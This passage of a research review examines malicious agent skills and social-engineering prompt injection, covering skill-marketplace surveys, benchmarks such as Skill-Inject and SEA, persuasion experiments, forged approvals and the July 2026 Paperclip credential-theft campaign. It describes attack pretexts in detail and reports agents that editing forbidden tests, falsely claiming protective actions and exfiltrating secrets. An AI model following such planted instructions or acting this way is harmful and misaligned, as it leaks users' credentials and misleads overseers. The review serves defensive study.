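These are counts of instances, and one skill can contain several. The table lists 60 overrides, but the researchers recorded 39 under their main category of that name, so the two counts must use different definitions or units. The table is a better guide to which techniques attackers choose than to how many skills use them.

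Coercive language in the narrow sense makes up only a fifth of the 164 instances, and it usually depends on the other techniques. An override changes whose instructions the agent treats as binding, and coercion makes refusal look like misconduct. Orders to keep the action secret and to proceed without the user's approval then prevent the user, the only person who could stop the attack, from intervening.

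An email skill in the survey combined four of these techniques. Its instructions were to add the attacker as a hidden recipient without asking the user's permission or mentioning the change in conversation. A skill for the chat service Slack barred the agent from using the tool it normally uses to ask its user questions. Liu and colleagues point out that an agent trained to follow instructions may carry out such an order, though a human developer who read it would not.

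### False safeguards and false procedures

Of the skills in the survey, AI Truthfulness Enforcer most resembled a fake security procedure. It posed as a safety tool for keeping an AI system truthful. Liu and colleagues found five attempts in it to override the agent's instructions and rated all five as critical. The attacker included a mandatory activation protocol and claimed that nobody could bypass the safeguard. The researchers argue that the skill exploits the user's desire for safety.

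A false incident-response procedure would exploit an agent's caution in the same way, by presenting obedience as the safe choice. But the truthfulness skill describes a permanent duty, while an incident is a temporary emergency that could excuse unusual steps. The skill is evidence that attackers have used a false safeguard to seek control of an agent, but the researchers don't report that it collected credentials.

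A later survey found skills that come closer to the theft itself. *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (Etteib, Lunghi and Bissyandé, 2026) scanned 134,934 skills from three marketplaces. A small language model picked out the passages most likely to work as instructions, and a larger one judged whether they were malicious. Two of the researchers then reviewed 359 of the flagged skills, confirmed 131 as malicious and could not agree on another 121.

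Of the 131 skills, 82 posed as ordinary tools, and 35 of those mainly targeted credentials. One supposedly prepared software for deployment. Its procedure was to search the project for files containing secrets, bundle them and upload them to what was described as the team's shared storage. According to the skill's description, everything would run without intermediate approval. Another skill posed as a secure backup for credentials and uploaded private keys.

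The deployment skill has the same stages as the log-viewer attack and presents collection, staging and exfiltration as one official task. Preparing a release is a plausible reason to gather configuration files and send them somewhere, so the attacker didn't need an emergency. Etteib and colleagues reviewed the text of these skills but don't report how many agents or users followed the procedure. The case still shows that written procedures for stealing secrets have reached public marketplaces, although the split between thieves and hijackers might have suggested this was unlikely.

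### The false prerequisite

Most attackers in the largest collection of real malicious skills used a simpler pretext. In *MalSkillBench*, Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026) gathered 703 malicious skills from the marketplace ClawHub. In 607 of them (86.3%), the documentation falsely claimed that the skill would not work until the user or agent installed another program, which was usually malware.

Guo and colleagues compare this to a phishing email in which a supposed IT department tells an employee to install an urgent update. A false prerequisite can work without the urgency. Software often does depend on other software, so the agent only has to finish what looks like the set-up and doesn't need to break a rule or hide anything from its user.

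Only 12 of the 703 skills (1.7%) mainly targeted the agent's own goals, identity or ranking of instructions. One skill file began with a mandatory policy that fixed the agent's reply, forbade any explanation and required it to act only by running commands. In the earlier survey, 24 of the 157 skills (15.3%) contained an instruction override. The two shares aren't directly comparable, because Guo and colleagues assigned each skill one main behaviour, while the earlier researchers counted every technique they found.

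Guo and colleagues criticise the earlier sample as too narrow, but they acknowledge that theirs is narrow too. Two accounts produced 81% of their skills, probably in part because they began with publicly reported cases and then looked for others by the same accounts. Text-based attacks may also be underrepresented because they are harder to detect. One scanner in their tests caught about 99% of attacks that involved code but only 74.8% of those that relied on written instructions alone. All three surveys predate the Paperclip skills campaign of July 2026.

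To cover attacks that are rare in public registries, Guo and colleagues had a language model write malicious skills and ran them with a real coding agent. Of 47 skills that tried to steal credentials through written instructions alone, 42 (89.4%) passed the test for inclusion in the benchmark. This is not an attack success rate, because a text-based skill passed even if the agent recognised the malicious instruction and refused it.

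### How context changes the meaning of an instruction

*Skill-Inject* (2026) is a controlled benchmark of how often agents obey instructions planted in skills. Each of its 202 tests pairs a poisoned skill with an ordinary task. In 76 tests, the planted instruction would be harmful in any context, such as deleting all the user's files. In the other 126, it is harmful only in some contexts.

An instruction to copy every edited document to a central server belongs to the second group. It is good practice if the company runs the server and theft if an attacker does. The wording can be identical in both cases, so an agent can't tell which it is by reading the skill more carefully. It needs information about what its organisation has authorised.

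The researchers therefore tested each contextual instruction with no relevant policy, with an operator policy that authorised the action, and with an operator policy that prohibited it. Carrying out the instruction is correct when the policy authorises it and a clear security failure when the policy prohibits it. A separate language model checked the agent's output, its files and a log of its commands to decide whether it had followed the instruction. The table shows how often each model carried out the planted instruction.

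| Model | No policy | Action authorised | Action prohibited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.6% | 12.2% | 2.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 26.6% | 1.4% | 7.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 30.2% | 21.6% | 6.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 32.4% | 30.9% | 24.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 36.7% | 57.6% | 33.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 37.4% | 58.3% | 41.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46.0% | 68.3% | 42.4% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | 57.6% | 74.8% | 45.3% |
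| GPT-5.2-Codex | 59.7% | 53.2% | 25.9% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 64.7% | 68.3% | 47.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 67.6% | 85.6% | 56.8% |

These figures come from the paper's full results. Its main text gives higher figures, from 41.0% to 79.0% without a policy. Haiku's low rate is partly due to weaker performance, since it completed only 64.8% of the ordinary tasks, while Opus 4.5 completed 96.1%.

A prohibition reduced the rate for every model except Gemini 2.5 Flash. GPT-5.2 fell from 30.2% to 6.5%, but Gemini 3 Flash still carried out more than half of the prohibited actions. An attacker who also controlled one sentence of the skill's short description, which the agent reads at startup, could undo much of this reduction. Across three models, that sentence raised the average rate under a prohibition from 26.1% to 43.7%.

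The authorising policy made seven models more likely to carry out the instruction but four less likely, including Opus 4.5, whose rate fell from 26.6% to 1.4%. The researchers presented each policy as a security protocol from the system administrator and ended it with an order to comply. In one case, Opus 4.5 dismissed the protocol as malicious text made to look authoritative, although in this test it came from the operator.

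This is the closest *Skill-Inject* comes to testing an official-sounding security procedure, and the models differed sharply. The researchers suggest that trying to force Opus 4.5 to trust the action made it more suspicious. The test can't isolate the effect of the commanding tone, because both policies used the same official framing and the test included no plainly worded version. The protocol also appeared in the operator's instructions, where an attacker who controls only a skill couldn't put it.

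Some of the planted instructions resemble the lure more closely. In one, the attacker presents the upload of files containing API keys as routine collection by an internal company server. In another, the attacker describes ransomware as a data-security measure. Both belong to a group of instructions that an agent should never follow, but models obeyed instructions in this group between 35.8% and 75.3% of the time. Those results cover 82 cases and the benchmark now has 76, so they may come from an earlier version. There is no separate success rate for either pretext.

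At least one real skill closely resembles these tests. Liu and colleagues found a near-exact copy of a legitimate presentation skill, with three added lines instructing the agent to run a backup script that secretly uploaded the user's files. *Skill-Inject* includes almost the same attack on a presentation skill. The copy in the registry may therefore have started as a researcher's demonstration, but it would still have uploaded the files of anyone who installed and used it.

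The models in these tests are now old, and newer ones generally resist injection better. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that single attempts at indirect injection succeeded 0.2% of the time against Claude Opus 5, down from 0.5% against Opus 4.8. This improvement may not fully extend to skills, because agents are supposed to obey them. *SkillHarm*, a later benchmark of attacks through skills, reports success rates of up to 86.3%, coincidentally the same figure as the share of false prerequisites in MalSkillBench.

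### Whether forceful wording makes a difference

None of these studies took one malicious instruction and varied its tone from polite to coercive. Tests with ordinary rules give some idea of the effect wording might have. *Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?* (2026) compares ways of wording the policies in a project's instruction file. Claude Code running Opus 5 complied with direct instructions 78.0% of the time. Adding a reason made no measurable difference (77.2%), but compliance fell to 64.2% when the policy was conditional.

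Other models behaved differently in further tests from the same study. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b complied more often when the instruction included a reason, while Claude Sonnet 5 complied more often without one. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) found that models also differ in how they respond to words of obligation. GPT-OSS, Qwen 3.5 and Llama 4 followed a rule at nearly the same high rate whether the wording was "must" or something weaker. With Grok and DeepSeek, compliance fell sharply when the wording was any weaker than a command.

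Firm orders rarely lowered compliance in these tests, but the rules were legitimate. The same firmness can look suspicious in text from a stranger, so it may not be an attacker's safest choice. Opus 4.5 seems to have found the administrator's protocol suspicious for this reason. Claude 3.7 Sonnet may have reacted the same way in MCPTox, where the importance tag made one type of attack far less successful.

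## False approvals and human persuasion tactics tested on models

Attackers who write malicious skills claim authority, say compliance is mandatory and give official-sounding reasons, much as con artists do with people. Researchers have tried many of the same tactics on models in controlled experiments. The tactics often work, at least on older or smaller models, but it is less clear whether they work for the same reasons they work on people. The experiments put the persuasion in chats, messages, stored notes or tool outputs, but never in a tool manifest.

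### Cialdini's seven principles

In his book *Influence*, the psychologist Robert Cialdini describes seven principles that make people more likely to agree to a request. Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, including Cialdini, tested all seven on language models in *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, published in PNAS in May 2026.

The models were Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, all with reasoning turned on. Each conversation asked for help making one of six regulated substances, such as a steroid or an opioid. For each persuasion principle, the researchers wrote one prompt that used it and a control prompt of similar length and tone that didn't. They ran 500 conversations for every combination of model, substance, principle and prompt type, or 126,000 in all. A language model then graded each answer as full, partial or no compliance, and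 its grades correlated at about 0.73 with those of two human raters.

Persuasion raised compliance from 35.3% to 51.3%. These rates include partial answers, as Dolan explains in *Human psychology tricks can bypass AI safety guardrails* (2026). The 35.3% baseline is a poor measure of how readily the models help drug makers in general, because the researchers chose substances that the models sometimes helped with and sometimes refused.

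| Principle | What the persuasive prompt adds | Control | With the principle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | The request comes from a famous expert | 25% | 35% |
| Commitment | The model first agrees to an easier, related request | 47% | 83% |
| Liking | Praise for the model | 19% | 26% |
| Reciprocity | The user does the model a favour first | 24% | 31% |
| Scarcity | Time is running out | 54% | 63% |
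| Social proof | Other people commonly do the same | 57% | 76% |
| Unity | The user and the model share an identity, such as family | 23% | 45% |

Compliance rose in all 21 combinations of model and principle, and 19 of the increases were statistically significant. Meincke and colleagues warn against using the table to rank the principles, since the size of each effect depended heavily on the wording. Even the control rates range from 19% to 57%. In the commitment test, the conversation already contains a full answer to an easier request when the model receives the harder one. Compliance may therefore rise because the model continues in the same style, without anything like a person's wish to be consistent.

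An earlier study by the same team found a larger effect on an older model, GPT-4o mini, whose compliance rose from 33.4% to 72.1%. That study included an easier request, for the model to insult the user, so the smaller effect in the later study doesn't show that newer models resist persuasion better. The three newer models are about a year old and were among the smaller ones their companies offered.

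These results apply only partly to tool manifests. In these tests the user did the persuading, and developers train models to help users. Models are supposed to give much less weight to text from third parties, so a model that gives in to a user's flattery may still ignore a stranger's tool description. But opening a configuration file is routine for a coding agent, so an attacker may need less persuasion to get that done than to get a drug recipe.

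Meincke and Shapiro told Dolan that newer models often resist a tactic once they detect it, with compliance falling sharply. For the time-pressure tests, the researchers had to surround the deadline with dull technical information to make it seem genuine. A reviewer who looks only for alarming language could therefore miss the more effective uses of time pressure.

### Telling the tactics apart

A false incident-response procedure combines several tactics, and a result for one is weak evidence about the others. The PIAtlas taxonomy in *SoK* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) helps separate them. It sorts prompt injections into six classes by how the attacker constructs the text, regardless of its goal or how it reaches the model. In the social-engineering class, the attacker makes a claim about the speaker or the real world and offers it as a reason to comply. The table applies five techniques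 from this class to the log-viewer example.

| Technique | The attacker's claim | In a false incident procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | The speaker has the right to give this order | The procedure comes from the security team |
| Urgency or threat | Delay will cause harm | The intruder is still active |
| Pretext, or claimed purpose | The action serves a legitimate end | Copying secrets preserves evidence |
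| Social proof | Others have already complied | Other teams have completed the procedure |
| Commitment | The agent has already agreed or begun | The agent started the investigation and should finish it |

Some text that looks like social engineering belongs to other classes. Marking an instruction as important manipulates the instruction itself, while claiming that a real deadline is near counts as urgency, so the importance tag in MCPTox tested emphasis, not urgency. Imitating the format of a system message fakes the source of the text, which is different from claiming authority in ordinary prose. Shaikh and Montaruli's weakest attack, which had a 3.3% success rate, relied on markers in the protocol's own style, so it probably belongs with the faked formats. Its low success rate is therefore weak evidence about whether plainly claiming to be the security team would work.

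Damianakis and Psounis also used a language model to label 8,663 published attacks by class. Its labels closely matched the first author's own on a sample of 300. Social engineering appeared in about 29% of the attacks from research benchmarks, but in 67% of a sample from a contest in which people attacked an email assistant with working defences. The difference shows what attackers choose when they face a defence, but it isn't evidence that those choices work, because only about 2% of the distinct entries in the contests Damianakis and Psounis collected achieved their goal.

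ASB and InjecAgent, two benchmarks that researchers often use to test agents, contained no social engineering, so a defence can score well on both without being tested against false reasons for obeying an instruction. EchoLeak, a real exploit that could steal data from Microsoft 365 Copilot through an email, did use such a reason. The attack text cited compliance as the reason for not mentioning the email, which combined an official duty with secrecy, as a false incident procedure might.

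### A false security approval in a software pipeline

*They'll Verify. They Just Won't Act* (Sidot, July 2026) tested a pretext much closer to incident response, an invented approval from a security team. Five agents handled changes to a fictional company's software. One sorted incoming requests, one wrote the code, one scanned it for security problems, one reviewed it, and one approved and deployed it. The only malicious input was an outsider's request for a feature that would report usage statistics. The requested code would send all the program's environment variables, including a planted fake secret, to the attacker's address.

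Sidot compared a plain version of the request with one that included a made-up approval number and a claim that security staff had already reviewed the change. An attack counted as successful if the deployed code would have sent the secret. Deployment was simulated, so no data left the system.

With the scanner in place, the plain request succeeded in 2 of 40 runs (5%) and the false approval in 4 of 40 (10%). Chance could easily produce a gap that small (Fisher's exact test, p ≈ 0.68). Sidot also reports that the scanner passed about 80% of the disguised changes that came with the false approval. In a larger set of runs with the plain request, it passed 77 of 119 changes (65%). The false approval may have made the scanner more lenient, but by at most about 15 percentage points.

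Removing the scanner made a much bigger difference. Without it, the false approval succeeded in 35% of runs when Sidot told each remaining checker that it was the only security control, and in 55% (11 of 20) when Sidot told them that others were checking too. The 55% is the study's headline result, but with only 20 runs its 95% confidence interval is about 32% to 77%. It's also unclear how much the false approval contributed to that result, because Sidot reports a comparison with the plain request only for the set-up that includes the scanner.

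The reviewers' written comments are better evidence that the approval mattered. Several cited the invented number as a reason to approve, and one noted that the code included environment variables before accepting that someone had cleared this in advance. A model's stated reason isn't always what caused its decision, but these comments at least show that the reviewers had noticed the problem. When Sidot asked the scanner to explain what it had checked, its blocking rate rose from 20% to 44% if it believed it was the only control, with no such rise if it believed others were checking.

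The models were already old in July 2026. GPT-4o did the reviewing, GPT-4o mini sorted the requests, and Claude Haiku 4.5 was the scanner. Every run used the same scenario, with each model in the same job. Sidot's company, Senthex, makes the firewall that recorded the runs, and the paper recommends controls based on provenance, which a security vendor could sell. But some of the data are unfavorable to the product, since the firewall's check for dangerous code flagged none of the 40 disguised changes.

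The agents here only had to let somebody else's code through, not steal anything themselves, and the false approval gave them an excuse to skip a check. A company that uses agents to review new skills or tool descriptions could face the same problem, because the text under review may include a claim that someone has already approved it.

### Forged permission and newer models

In *The Troy Moment*, Zhang (2026) tested false permission on GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Each agent had to repair a real software bug, but one of the project's tests required behaviour that no correct repair could produce, so the agent could pass it only by editing the test file, which its instructions prohibited. In some runs, the agent also received a message claiming that someone in charge had authorised the edit. In others, it learned that another agent had made the same edit without punishment.

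Fable 5.1 made no forbidden edits in any condition. According to Zhang, it rejected the forged permission because the message lacked the authority to override the original rule. GPT-5.6 Sol made the forbidden edit in 2 of 7 runs with a full set of tools, and in none when changing a file took more effort. Gemini made the edit in 1 of 5 runs under a different version of the instructions and undid it on the next turn.

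Across all three models, forged permission led to a forbidden edit in 3 of 52 valid runs, and the example of an unpunished peer led to one in 0 of 53. For these agents, a claim of authority seems to have been more dangerous than social proof. However, the numbers are tiny, and some versions of the instructions said that another agent's behaviour did not create permission. The agents had also been clearly told not to make the edit, whereas a developer who asks an agent to look at a log file may never have thought to tell it not to send secrets to the log viewer.

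### Authority compared with plain wording

In *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents*, Rashidi (2026) changed only the wording of the planted instruction and kept the malicious action and its target the same. The May 2026 study tested GPT-4o mini in 20 office scenarios, with the instruction placed in the output of the first tool the agent was expected to call.

| Wording of the planted instruction | Successes in 20 runs | Attack success rate |
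|---|---|---|
| A new role or mode for the agent | 15 | 75% |
| Authority | 12 | 60% |
| A benefit to the user | 11 | 55% |
| Neutral | 5 | 25% |

Authority wording did better than neutral wording by 35 percentage points, but the p-value was 0.054, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. Rashidi calculates that 28 runs per wording would have given an 80% chance of detecting a gap of that size. The authority wording also combined claims of official status with urgency, compliance duties and orders to override earlier instructions, so even a statistically significant result would have applied to the combination rather than to authority alone.

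Rashidi compared the other wordings only with authority and found no significant differences. Comparing them with neutral wording is more informative. For the new-role wording, the same statistical test gives a p-value of about 0.004, which would remain significant after correcting for all six pairwise comparisons. The user-benefit wording did almost as well as authority. An attacker therefore seems to gain from using some kind of framing on this model, even if it isn't an official one.

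Claude Haiku 4.5 followed none of the planted instructions with the authority wording. But in 9 of its 20 runs with the instruction in the first tool's output, it called no tools and so never received the instruction. The other 11 runs are better evidence of resistance. The same model gave way to many kinds of persuasion from a user in Meincke and colleagues' tests, which is some reason to think that resistance depends on the source of the message as well as the tactic.

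Boots (2026), in *Agent-to-Agent Synthetic Social Engineering on the Web*, found no effect of authority in a different set-up. An agent preparing a short briefing received a proposal from another agent to publish it, although the user had not approved publication. The agent asked to publish in all 60 runs, whether or not the other agent claimed a special role, so an authority claim could not have raised the rate. In a second test, the agent never marked a claim as verified without evidence, with or without the authority claim. Neither result shows that authority is ineffective in general.

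Boots also tested commitment in another 60 pairs of runs, in which the agent had agreed earlier to help prepare the briefing. When the other agent cited that agreement as a reason to publish, unauthorised requests rose from 43.3% to 96.7%. But the appeal replaced a neutral sentence that, in the example Boots gives, invited the agent to judge the proposal on its merits. Part of the increase may therefore come from removing that invitation. The agent also made unauthorised requests in every run with no earlier agreement, which is hard to explain if a sense of commitment was the main cause. The model, Qwen3-4B, is also very small.

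### Longer attacks by impostors

Real social engineers adapt to the answers they get. *SEA* (He, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested this in November 2026 with a personal agent that could make payments, read messages and look up passwords on a simulated phone or computer. The attacker, played by another model, GPT-5.4, posed as someone the user knew or as an official, built trust over many messages, and then asked for money or sensitive information. Whenever the agent refused, the attacker could switch tactics, for example from urgency to an emotional appeal.

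Every one of the 11 models fell for at least some of the attacks. On the Chinese-language tasks, attack success rates ranged from 16.9% for GPT-6 to 84.3% for Qwen3-8B. Ten of the models also did the English tasks, where rates ranged from 38.8% to 94.4%. An attack counted as a success if the agent made an unauthorised payment or leaked sensitive information, so these rates cover more than stolen credentials.

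The agents rarely checked what the impostor told them. In the easier tasks they could call a relative, who would truthfully deny the story, but every model made less than a third of the checks scored in the benchmark, and GPT-6 made only 13.8%. Some agents also falsely said they had taken protective steps. Claude Opus 4.6 made 195 claims about actions it had not taken, and one agent said it had called the police when it had used no tool to do so.

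He and colleagues repeated the tasks with open prompt injection added to the attacker's messages, such as orders to ignore safety rules. This raised the attacker's success rate against eight of the models, including GPT-6, where it rose from 16.9% to 42.5%. Against Claude Opus 4.6, it fell from 35.0% to 15.6%. Opus may have reacted to the orders as the models in Dolan's interview reacted to obvious persuasion. If so, an attacker who sticks to a plausible story could do better against such a model than one who also gives it orders.

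Both versions of the attack included persuasion, so comparing them can't show how much the persuasion added. An attacker also has fewer options in a tool description than in a conversation, because they can't use it to answer objections, though a malicious server's later responses might serve a similar purpose.

### Hackers who posed as security testers

In at least one real case, attackers told a model they were doing security work as a pretext. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a group that the company calls GTG-1002 and considers Chinese state-sponsored. The group used Claude Code against roughly 30 organisations in September 2025 and broke into a handful of them. Its operators told Claude that they worked for legitimate cybersecurity firms and were using it for defensive testing.

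Claude then looked for weaknesses, collected credentials from the targets' systems and tested where they worked. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. The sustained activity eventually exposed the operation, but the pretext had worked long enough for the attacks to begin.

The case shows that claiming to do defensive security work can help attackers get a model to handle stolen credentials. How much the claim contributed by itself is less clear, because the operators also split the work into small technical tasks that each looked legitimate. Anthropic doesn't say how often Claude refused. The claim also came from the people operating the agent, whom it had reason to treat as its users. An attacker who writes a tool manifest has to overcome the agent's duty to a different user, who never asked for a security operation.

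### Three explanations

One explanation is that models learn from human writing to respond to persuasion. Meincke and colleagues point out that training text is full of people who defer to experts, return favours and keep their commitments. Developers then train models further on human ratings, which tend to reward cooperative answers. Damianakis and Psounis give much the same account of why social engineering works.

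The best evidence for this explanation comes from Dolan's interview, in which Meincke and Shapiro said that models were more likely to do something if a survey of people recommended it, but that a survey of AIs had no effect. A model that followed any supporting statement should have responded to both. The models' backlash against obvious tactics also resembles human behaviour, although safety training on known attacks could produce it too.

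A second explanation, which doesn't depend on psychology, is that models follow instructions. An agent may carry out a request because nothing tells it not to, and the official story may add little. *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (Leong, 2026) provides some support. Leong placed notes in the memory of agents that could delete files. One note used forged authority to order the deletion. Another was written as a casual request from a colleague, who claimed no authority and said that the folder held old scratch files.

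All ten models acted on the casual request, each in 71 to 150 of 150 trials. Six of them followed it more often than the forged order. Claude Sonnet 5, for example, never followed the forged order but deleted the files for the colleague in at least 71 trials. For these six models, the display of authority seems to have been a warning sign that the ordinary request, with its mundane reason, lacked.

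The comparison is flawed because the casual note gave a reason, so it wasn't a bare instruction, and Leong tested it three days after the forged one. No rule prohibited the deletion, so complying with a polite request was not clearly a mistake. Leong has also withdrawn several claims from the paper's first version and has not released the data. Still, Rashidi's results point in a similar direction. Citing a benefit to the user worked about as well as citing authority, and even neutral wording succeeded in a quarter of runs.

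The third explanation is that the agent can't tell whether the claim is true. If a security team really had approved Sidot's change, a reviewer might reasonably have let it through. On this view, the agent may be reasoning soundly from false information. A person who gets a suspicious call can hang up and ring the company's own number, but an agent often has only the text in its context. Leong notes that a model can't tell from a stored message alone whether the authority claimed in it is genuine.

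Asking the model to look harder doesn't solve this. When Leong told models to examine a note before acting, Claude Sonnet 4.6 expressed suspicion of the forged order in all 150 trials, but it did the same for a harmless maintenance note, so it had become more suspicious without getting better at telling the two apart. A lack of means to verify can't fully explain the problem, because agents in He and colleagues' tests often had a reliable way to check and didn't use it. GPT-5.6 Sol did once consult a project's public history before deciding about a forged permission.

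The explanations are compatible, and different ones may matter more for different models. Most of the existing results fit all of them equally well. For instance, the 66.0% success rate for foreign-language compliance pretexts could reflect deference to official duties, ordinary obedience or the lack of any way to check the duty. The best defense depends on the cause. Training against persuasion would help with deference, clear limits on whose instructions count would help with obedience, and a trustworthy record of real incidents and approvals would help with checking.

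### An experiment to separate them

A test could use a tool description that asks an agent to send a fake secret to a server the researchers control. The researchers would vary the reason given, who is said to have issued the order, and what the agent can find out about it, and keep everything else the same. *Silence Is Endorsement* (2026) already uses part of this design by letting a claim of authorisation vary independently of its verification status.

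| Change in the test | If models learned persuasion from people | If models mostly follow instructions | If models can't verify claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the reason but keep the request | Compliance falls | Little change | Compliance falls |
| Attribute the order to an automated system with the same authority as the security team | Compliance falls | Little change | Little change |
| Show the agent a reliable record that no such incident exists | Some effect of the wording remains | Little change | The effect of the false claim disappears |

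The second row matters most for the comparison with people. An automated system can have the same right to give an order as a human official, so a model that only weighed the evidence should treat the two alike. The third row needs two versions, one in which the record appears in the agent's context automatically and one in which the agent has to look it up. If compliance fell only in the first version, the agent could use the record but didn't look it up, which is the pattern He and colleagues' results suggest.

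The researchers should also include a real incident with a confirmed procedure. Otherwise, a model that refuses everything related to security would look best. In Boots's tests, one condition produced very few unauthorised requests only because the agent had failed to do the work at all.

The experiment would have to be much larger than most of those so far. Meincke and colleagues' study found an authority effect of 25% to 35%, and by the formula Rashidi uses, detecting a rise of that size takes about 330 runs for each wording. For a model that rarely falls for the attack, detecting a rise from 2% to 4% takes about 1,140. The runs should use different scenarios where possible, since a model with its randomness turned down tends to give the same answer each time. Leong found that 25 apparent cases of a model doubting an order and then obeying it came from only 12 distinct responses.

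## The Paperclip campaign of July 2026

In July 2026, an attacker set out to steal credentials from people who wanted to use Paperclip, an open-source program for managing teams of AI agents. The attacker copied Paperclip's skills, waited until the copies became popular, and then added a false installation procedure that led agents to run a secret-stealing program. The procedure didn't concern incident response, but it was falsely presented as official in a real tool manifest.

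The fullest account is *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* by Zenity Labs, the research arm of Zenity. Zenity sells security products for AI agents, so it benefits when companies worry about malicious skills.

### Six days of clean skills

The attacker distributed the copies through skills.sh, a public skill directory run by the cloud company Vercel. The attacker also used fake packages on the Python Package Index (PyPI), the main public source of Python software, to target users of Browser Use, a tool that lets agents operate a web browser.

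| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 2 | The attacker registers a look-alike web domain, creates a GitHub organisation that imitates Paperclip's, and copies the Paperclip source code into it |
| July 5 | skills.sh shows the first installs of the copied skills, which are still identical to the originals |
| July 6 | The attacker adds malicious code to the copied Paperclip server but leaves the skills alone |
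| July 11 | The attacker puts the same malicious setup document in seven places among the skills |
| July 13 | The attacker publishes a fake Browser Use package on PyPI |
| July 20 | The attacker publishes a fake Paperclip package on PyPI |
| July 30 | The attacker adds a script that runs automatically when someone installs the copied Paperclip |
| August 2 | Vercel and Microsoft, which owns GitHub, remove the skills and repositories |

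The attacker named the look-alike organisation Paperclip and reused the real project's description. An early copy of the organisation's GitHub page lists no public members and recommends the real Paperclip package, which the attacker later warned agents not to use.

Vercel's *Building a self-driving skills.sh leaderboard* explains that anyone can get a skill into the directory by putting it in a public GitHub repository and having people install it. The directory ranks skills by installs, which it counts by skill name and repository rather than by version. Installs of the harmless copies therefore still counted after the attacker changed their text. This is the "rug pull" that Invariant Labs described for tool descriptions, except that the attacker exploited a popularity ranking instead of one user's approval.

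The skills turned malicious on July 11. That day, they ranked eighth on the directory's 24-hour trending list, which showed about 7,800 installs for the leading skill and 46,600 across six of the skills.

The skills were clean for only six days after their first recorded installs, and the code around them for only one, although according to The Next Web's *Malicious AI ‘skills’ turned agents into credential thieves, at scale*, "the trick was patience". If the trending list counted a single day's installs, the clean days produced less than a fifth of the eventual 1.7 million installs, even if each was as busy as July 11. The clean period seems to have helped mainly by getting the skills onto the trending list, where more people would find them once they were malicious.

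### From a harmless skill to a credential collector

The chain began with one of several skills whose main files contained no harmful command. One of them, paperclip-board, lets a user manage a group of agents by chat, for example by approving a budget or "hiring" a new agent. If Paperclip wasn't available on the user's computer, its instructions sent the agent to the separate setup document. Other skills sent the agent to the main Paperclip skill, which referred to the setup document.

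Because skills load in stages, the agent opened this document only when it needed to install or start Paperclip. A reviewer could read the whole main file and find nothing wrong. Claude Code Marketplaces' *Paperclip Board*, a listing in another directory, summarises the skill as a way to manage a server that is already running, not to install one. This is a fair summary of the main file but gives no hint of the danger. The skill's short description, copied on the directory page *Getpaperclipai Skills*, mentioned the setup document only as the place to find installation instructions.

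In the setup document, the attacker claimed that the look-alike repository was the only supported source of Paperclip and warned against the genuine package. The procedure had the agent download a small program from the attacker's server, run it and delete it. It also switched off the usual check of the server's identity, a step that legitimate installations should rarely need. The agent then installed the attacker's copy of Paperclip, so the user would still have received something that looked right.

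The downloaded program was a credential collector of about 10 kilobytes. It searched 127 locations on a Mac or Linux computer, or 108 on Windows, for secrets such as cloud credentials and SSH keys. It also looked for the settings of AI coding tools. It bundled whatever it found with details about the computer and its user, then sent the bundle to the attacker.

Zenity Labs found three other ways in which the attacker could start the theft:

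- A developer or agent used one of the fake Python packages.
- Someone installed the copied Paperclip after July 30, which started the collector automatically.
- Someone used certain functions of the copied Paperclip server, which had contained malicious code since July 6.

None of these needed the setup document's false claim to carry out the theft, and the Python packages could have stolen from developers who didn't use an agent at all. But agents could still be persuaded at an earlier step, because the attacker also published a Browser Use skill that told them to install the fake package.

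### An official procedure without an emergency

Zenity Labs describes the "only supported" claim as borrowed authority. The claim resembles an incident-response pretext because the attacker claimed to know the official procedure and gave the agent a reason to take a step that would otherwise look strange. The attacker also discouraged the agent from using the genuine package, much as someone faking incident-response instructions might discourage it from contacting the real security team. In another file, the attacker presented skills.sh as the authoritative source for skills and told agents not to replace its links with GitHub links.

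The campaign relied on a much more ordinary kind of authority, though, since software projects do decide which installation methods they support. The agent only had to accept the false claim that this repository belonged to the real project, not that a breach was under way or that someone had exceptional powers. The closest match in the earlier surveys is the false prerequisite that Guo and colleagues found in most of the real malicious skills they studied.

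The installation procedure also fitted what the user wanted. The agent needed Paperclip for the task, so it opened the malicious document. A false incident-response procedure, by contrast, interrupts the task with an emergency the user never mentioned. The attacker also didn't have to justify collecting credentials, because the instructions covered only an installation.

Vibe Index's *getpaperclipai/paperclip* lists 21 skills in the look-alike repository, including one for handling security advisories. Zenity Labs doesn't report that the attacker put a false incident-response procedure in that skill, though it would have been a natural place for one.

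The campaign shows that an attacker can get a procedure falsely presented as official into popular skills. It is much weaker evidence of how agents would react to a false emergency. Zenity Labs ran the skills in a test environment and saw the setup instructions deliver the collector, but it doesn't report which models it used or how often an agent refused.

### The agent launched the thief

Several accounts of the campaign mistakenly describe the agent itself as searching for the secrets. The Next Web reports that the attackers instructed agents to find SSH keys and other credentials, bundle them and send them out. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* gives a similar account. The mistake also appears outside the press, in Zenity's (2026) blog post about that year's Black Hat security conference.

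In the chain that Zenity Labs recovered, the agent launched a program that collected the secrets. The fake Python packages worked similarly. OSV's *MAL-2026-10484* (2026), an entry in a public database of software vulnerabilities and malicious packages, describes how the fake Browser Use package's own code gathered the secrets and sent them to the attacker.

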